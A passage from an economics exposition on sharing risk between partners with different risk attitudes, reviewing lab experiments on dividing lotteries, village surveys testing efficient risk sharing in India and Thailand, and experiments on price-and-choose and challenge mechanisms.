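| A division at least possibly better for both than the equal split | 11 | 12 | 4 |
| The equal split of the lottery | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| Something worse than the equal split for at least one partner | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| The equal split, when both had made the same first choice | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pairs | 13 | 22 | 23 |

When the pairs only had to choose between two divisions, almost all chose the efficient one. (The experimenters had to end one pair's dispute, which the table counts as an equal split.) When the pairs had to find a better division themselves, over half still improved on the equal split, though only two pairs found exactly the division that matched their earlier choices.

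Equal divisions became more common when pairs were also offered a sure £20. Seven pairs took it and split it equally, although at least one partner in each would have been better off with half of the lottery. Leaving out the last row of results, 4 of 21 pairs agreed on an equal division in the second version, without the £20 option, and 17 of 21 did in the third, with it. If the extra option had made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 5,000 experiments.

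Fairness does not seem to explain the equal splits, since only two messages in all the negotiations clearly argued that the partners should end up with the same amount after the draw. Bone and colleagues suggest instead that partners who must choose a prospect as well as a division simplify the problem by assuming an equal division. The messages offer little direct support for this either, but it would explain why nearly everyone split equally in 1997, when choosing the prospect was the main task.

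If the explanation is right, business partners should avoid negotiating the choice of venture and its division at the same time. Partners with exponential utility lose nothing by agreeing on the division first. Offering partners a short menu that includes the efficient division would also help, since pairs chose it much more often when they could see it.

The stakes were small, however. If both partners in the example had exponential utility, their choices would imply risk tolerances of about £17 and £6, and moving from the equal split to the efficient division would be worth only 12p to the first partner and 34p to the second. A tolerance of £6 is also hard to believe, because someone who had it would refuse an even chance of losing £4 or winning any sum, however large. Matthew Rabin pointed out this general problem with small-stakes choices in 2000. The experiment is therefore good evidence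 that people can notice and use differences in caution, but it doesn't reliably show how much risk they would bear in a real venture.

### What village surveys measure

Farmers in poor villages face much more serious risks, such as drought, illness and crop disease. They can help each other with gifts and loans. By the mutuality principle, if a village shares its risks efficiently, a household's consumption depends only on what the whole village has. Researchers therefore usually test the prediction that a household should not consume more when its own income rises, after allowing for changes in the village's consumption.

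Robert Townsend applied this idea to three villages in southern India in *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994). Households' consumption tended to rise and fall with the village average, and their own income, illness or unemployment had little further effect. Townsend statistically rejected fully efficient sharing, but the villages came much closer to it than one might expect of places with hardly any formal insurance.

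Many later studies, in rich and poor countries, also rejected efficient sharing. An exception is a 2001 study by Masao Ogaki and Qiang Zhang, which did not reject it for villages in Pakistan, although the same test rejected it for two villages in India. *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences* (Mazzocco and Saini, 2012) helps to explain the different results by pointing out that the standard test assumes all households have the same attitude to risk, which may be roughly true in some places and false in others.

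### Why assuming equal preferences can mislead

Suppose A and B are now farmers, still with exponential utility and risk tolerances of 30 and 10. A grows a crop that does very well in good years, and B grows a safer one. They pool their harvests and share the total efficiently, so A's consumption rises or falls by three quarters of any change in the total.

| Year | A's income | B's income | Total | A's consumption | B's consumption |
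|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor harvest | 30 | 50 | 80 | 35 | 45 |
| Good harvest | 100 | 60 | 160 | 95 | 65 |
| Good harvest, with luck on B's side | 60 | 100 | 160 | 95 | 65 |

Between the last two years, A's income falls by 40 units and B's rises by 40, but neither farmer's consumption changes, so both are completely insured against individual bad luck.

Between the first and second years, A's consumption rises by 60 and B's by 20. If they had the same exponential utility, efficient sharing would raise each by 40. A's income also rises by more than B's, by 70 compared with 10, so a researcher who assumed equal preferences would conclude that each farmer had kept two thirds of the difference instead of sharing it. With all three years of data, a regression that controlled for the total and for lasting differences between the farmers would give an estimate of 0.15 for the effect of a household's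 own income on its consumption, when the true effect is zero.

Mazzocco and Saini show that this error makes a household's own income appear to matter if less risk-averse households choose incomes that depend more on the whole economy. That seems likely, since a farmer who minds risk less has more reason to plant a risky crop. In *Heterogeneity and Tests of Risk Sharing* (2011), Sam Schulhofer-Wohl found that more risk-tolerant workers in the United States tended to hold jobs whose pay rose and fell more with the economy. After correcting for this, he found that individual income shocks had only a small effect on consumption.

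The same test can also err in the opposite direction. If the most cautious households had the riskiest incomes, it could make a village that shared risk badly look efficient.

### Villages, castes and Thai households

Mazzocco and Saini's alternative starts by estimating a curve for each household that shows how its spending changes with the total available to its group. If two households have the same preferences and share risk efficiently, their curves never cross, because the household with the larger weight receives more at every total. The curves for A and B cross, because A consumes less than B after a poor harvest and more after a good one. If households share risk efficiently, such a crossing indicates that their preferences differ.

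Two further tests examine efficiency itself. Mazzocco and Saini prove that efficient sharing has just two testable consequences when researchers assume only that utilities are concave and increase with consumption, and do not observe changes in wages. These consequences follow from the mutuality principle, which holds that a household's spending depends only on the group's total, and comonotonicity, which holds that it rises with that total.

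Mazzocco and Saini used Indian village surveys by the International Crops Research Institute for the Semi-Arid Tropics to test whether households have the same preferences, and strongly rejected that assumption. They also rejected efficient sharing within whole villages, but not within castes. In a 2008 draft, they supported this with evidence that members of the same caste often make each other loans and transfers. If households share risk mainly within their caste, as these results suggest they may, then the caste is the right group to test, not the village.

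Researchers dispute how much the new tests changed the conclusion. In Mazzocco and Saini's draft, the standard test rejected efficiency within castes, so allowing for different preferences reversed the result. Shrinivas and Fafchamps (2018) found that the published paper had misreported the results of the standard test. In their comment, *Testing Efficient Risk Sharing with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences*, they wrote that the correct results make a less compelling case for taking different preferences into account. Mazzocco and Saini published a short reply.

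The correction weakens the evidence that the error mattered much in these villages, but it does not affect the logic of the farmers' example, which does not depend on data. The result for castes also needs some caution, because failing to reject efficient sharing does not establish it, and it is usually harder to reject anything with a test that assumes less about utilities.

Saving also makes risk sharing harder to detect, because a household that saves in good years and spends in bad ones may have steady consumption even if its neighbours never help it. In *Risk Pooling and Precautionary Saving in Village Economies*, Fafchamps and Shrinivas propose a method that allows for saving by the whole group and for differences in risk tolerance and patience.

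The best-known evidence for efficient risk sharing among households with different preferences comes from Thailand. In *Heterogeneity and Risk Sharing in Village Economies* (2014), Pierre-André Chiappori, Krislert Samphantharak, Sam Schulhofer-Wohl and Robert Townsend first assumed that each village shares risk fully and estimated households' risk tolerances from their consumption. Under this assumption, a household whose consumption moves strongly with the village's must be relatively tolerant of risk. They found that risk tolerance differed widely between households and, after allowing for these differences, could not reject full insurance.

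These estimates would be unreliable if the villages did not share risk fully, since a household's consumption may vary because it lacks insurance rather than because it tolerates risk. If the estimates are right, the differences in risk tolerance matter for policy. Chiappori and his co-authors calculated that removing the risk that affects a whole village would help the average household but hurt the most risk-tolerant ones, by several per cent of their consumption, because the others in effect pay them to bear that risk.

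The venture shows how this can happen. If B owned all of it and A bought three quarters at the competitive price of 5.69, A would gain 12.74 and B would have a position worth 11.83. If a government replaced the venture with a sure 50 before they traded, B would have the 50, but A would lose the 12.74 because there would be no risk to take on.

Village surveys reveal little about how people reach an efficient division, because the same pattern of consumption could come from gifts, loans, family obligations or bargaining. Researchers have to impose a particular procedure to learn whether it works.

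### Price and choose with two alternatives

Yukihiko Funaki, Yukio Koriyama, Matías Núñez and Giacomo Rostagno tested price and choose with two players and two alternatives in an unpublished 2025 working paper, *Price and choose: an experiment*. They also tested price, accept and choose, in which the second player may reject the prices, and compared both mechanisms with the ultimatum game.

In their later theoretical paper, Funaki and colleagues report that both mechanisms achieved a high rate of efficiency and that participants behaved consistently across games. They give no percentages there and do not say how the players divided the gain. They call for more experiments to test whether the predicted divisions emerge in practice.

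The missing divisions matter because a high rate of efficiency would not confirm the rest of the theory. Suppose A posts prices for only two divisions of the venture, 50/50 and 75/25. The prices must add up to zero, so A chooses only x, the amount that A pays B for taking 75/25 and that B pays A for taking 50/50. B prefers 75/25 whenever x is more than 0.36. The choice is therefore efficient whether A offers 0.40 or 1.20, and only an offer that is too low leads to the wrong division.

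The two-alternative game is also the easiest version of price and choose. With ten alternatives, the first player has to set nine independent prices, and with three players, the first must also predict the prices the second will post. Success with one price does not show that people could handle more alternatives or more players.

A's main risk is that B may punish a low offer, as people often do in the ultimatum game even though it costs them money. At the equilibrium prices here, B could reduce A's result from 18.07 to 15.97 by picking 50/50, without making itself worse off.

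Echenique and Núñez mention an experiment by Alexander Brown and Rodrigo Velez (2016) on related procedures, in which two people divide an indivisible object and money. The second movers tended to be adversarial. As with the three-division menu, A can guard against this by making 75/25 a little more attractive to B. If A raised the offer from 0.36 to 0.61, B would lose 0.50 by picking 50/50. Figures from the 2025 experiment could help show whether people in A's position see this, and whether losing 0.50 is enough to stop an angry B.

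### Why people lie when truth pays

Aghion and colleagues tested Moore and Repullo's challenge mechanism in the laboratory. The mechanism was meant to set the price of a good at half its value to the buyer, which was either 70 or 20. The buyer announced a value, and if the seller challenged it, the buyer paid a fine of 25 and received a counter-offer. The counter-offer was worth accepting only if the buyer had announced a low value for a good worth 70.

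The table shows what a buyer with a good worth 70 earns, assuming that the buyer makes the best choice after a challenge.

| Buyer's announcement | If the seller does not challenge | If the seller challenges |
|---|---|---|
| High (true) | 35 | −25 |
| Low (false) | 60 | 20 |

If sellers challenge only lies, a buyer earns 35 by telling the truth and 20 by lying. Sellers in the experiment came close to this when everyone knew the value, challenging over 90 per cent of lies and less than 5 per cent of truthful announcements. Buyers also responded to challenges almost exactly as predicted. Yet buyers with a good worth 70 lied more than 30 per cent of the time.

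Buyers' beliefs explain much of this. A buyer who expects sellers to challenge every lie still does better by lying if the chance that they challenge a truthful report is above 25 per cent. Aghion and colleagues asked buyers what they expected and rewarded accurate answers. Most of the buyers who lied thought lying would pay better, but so did most of those who told the truth. Much of the honesty in the experiment therefore seems to have come from a preference for honesty rather than from the mechanism.

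The researchers then removed the seller's right to challenge a high announcement, so honest buyers no longer had to fear an unjustified challenge. When everyone knew the value, lying fell sharply, which is good evidence that this fear had caused most of it.

Buyers lied more often when traders were unsure of the value. When the traders' information was right only 90 or 95 per cent of the time, the share of buyers who announced a low value despite information that it was high rose by 15 to 25 percentage points and did not fall with experience. Buyers lied about as often when the information was right 99 per cent of the time as when it was right 95 per cent of the time. Removing challenges to high announcements did not solve the problem in these cases.

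Risk aversion could make the problem worse outside the laboratory. Suppose sellers challenge 90 per cent of lies and 5 per cent of truthful announcements. A buyer then earns 32 on average by telling the truth and 24 by lying. But a buyer with B's exponential utility and a risk tolerance of 10 would value telling the truth at only 4.50 and lying at 21.03, because only telling the truth risks a loss of 25. This calculation is illustrative, and few people are that cautious about laboratory stakes. Yet parties who want to share risk are by definition risk averse, so a mechanism that relies on large fines may work especially badly for them.

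Retaliation is a separate problem. In the experiment by Aghion and colleagues, a buyer caught lying could punish the seller by refusing the counter-offer, but this would cost the buyer 45. The researchers made retaliation expensive to study beliefs separately. Ernst Fehr, Michael Powell and Tom Wilkening examined retaliation directly in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) and found that large fines provoked buyers to retaliate against sellers whose challenges were justified. A seller who expects this may let a lie pass, which makes lying more attractive. A mechanism redesigned to take these reactions into account produced more truth-telling.

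Price and choose avoids some of these difficulties because it has no fines and, with two parties, only the one who posts prices can suffer from misjudging the other. But the chooser gives up little or nothing by taking revenge, whereas the buyers in Aghion and colleagues' study gave up a great deal. Results for one mechanism, good or bad, are therefore weak evidence about the other.

### Other sequential mechanisms

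The closest successful precedent is shortlisting, in which one party to a dispute names a shortlist of arbitrators and the other picks one of them. Geoffroy de Clippel, Kfir Eliaz and Brian Knight tested it in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* (2014) and found that it outperformed a common procedure in which the parties simultaneously veto and rank the candidates. According to Echenique and Núñez, subgame-perfect equilibrium predicted behaviour well both in that experiment and in a 2016 replication by Colin Camerer and others.

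Shortlisting resembles price and choose because one party restricts or prices the options and the other makes a single choice. But shortlisting involves no money, so the first mover can be selfish only in choosing which names to list. Posting prices lets the first mover take the gain more precisely and gives the chooser a clearer reason to resent it.

In *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma* (1999), James Andreoni and Hal Varian let each player in a prisoner's dilemma offer, before play, to pay the other for cooperating. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each gains individually by not cooperating. In theory, suitable offers make both cooperate. In the experiment, the offers made cooperation considerably more common but far from universal, and participants' concern for equality and cooperation seemed to affect how they responded. Offers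 of payment can therefore move people towards an efficient result even when they do not follow the theory exactly.

More stages seem to make this harder. Aghion and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which Martin Sefton and Abdullah Yavas compared mechanisms with 4, 8 and 12 stages. In theory, only the two longer versions gave participants the right incentives, but the shortest one worked best. This is a reason to doubt that long chains of parties would calculate their prices correctly under price and choose.

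*The effect of choosing a proposer through a bidding procedure* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared simplified versions of two bargaining procedures that lead to the Shapley value in theory. In one, participants bid for the right to make a proposal. The other has no bidding and gives the Shapley value only on average. The procedure without bidding was significantly more efficient, which may be a reason not to add an auction for the first move.

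If A and B drew lots for the first move instead of bidding for it, B would be only 0.07 worse off, and even slight confusion about how to bid could easily cause a larger loss. The comparison is indirect because these participants were bargaining, not posting prices for a menu of options.

### Pricing a risk remains untested

Nobody seems to have published a test of price and choose on the problem for which Ogaku proposes it, and none of these experiments asked people to post prices for different divisions of a risk. Bone and colleagues had pairs divide a risk without price schedules. Funaki and colleagues tested price schedules, but their account does not mention dividing a risk. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2017), in *Asset pricing and risk-sharing in a complete market*, studied both prices and risk in a laboratory market for financial assets.

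An obvious next experiment would combine the two designs. Participants would first show how cautious they are by dividing £20 between the colours, as in York. One partner would then see the other's choice, post prices for several divisions of their joint lottery, and let the other pick one. A comparison group could negotiate freely over the same lottery, to show whether the mechanism does better than ordinary bargaining.

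The first difficulty is that a partner who sees the other make one choice between green and red can estimate only roughly what the other would pay for each division. Experimenters can avoid this by paying participants in chances to win a fixed prize, using a conversion table that in theory gives each person a utility function the experimenters have chosen. Both partners could then know both functions exactly. But such an experiment would test whether people can work out the right prices, not how they deal with their own dislike of risk.

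The second difficulty is that the gain is small. For the partners in the York example, the efficient division is worth only 46p more than the equal split. If the menu contained just these two divisions, the equilibrium prices would be 17p and −17p, so carelessness or annoyance could easily determine which one the partners chose. The gain grows faster than the stakes. Doubling both prizes would raise the gain to about £1.44 if the partners' risk tolerances stayed the same.
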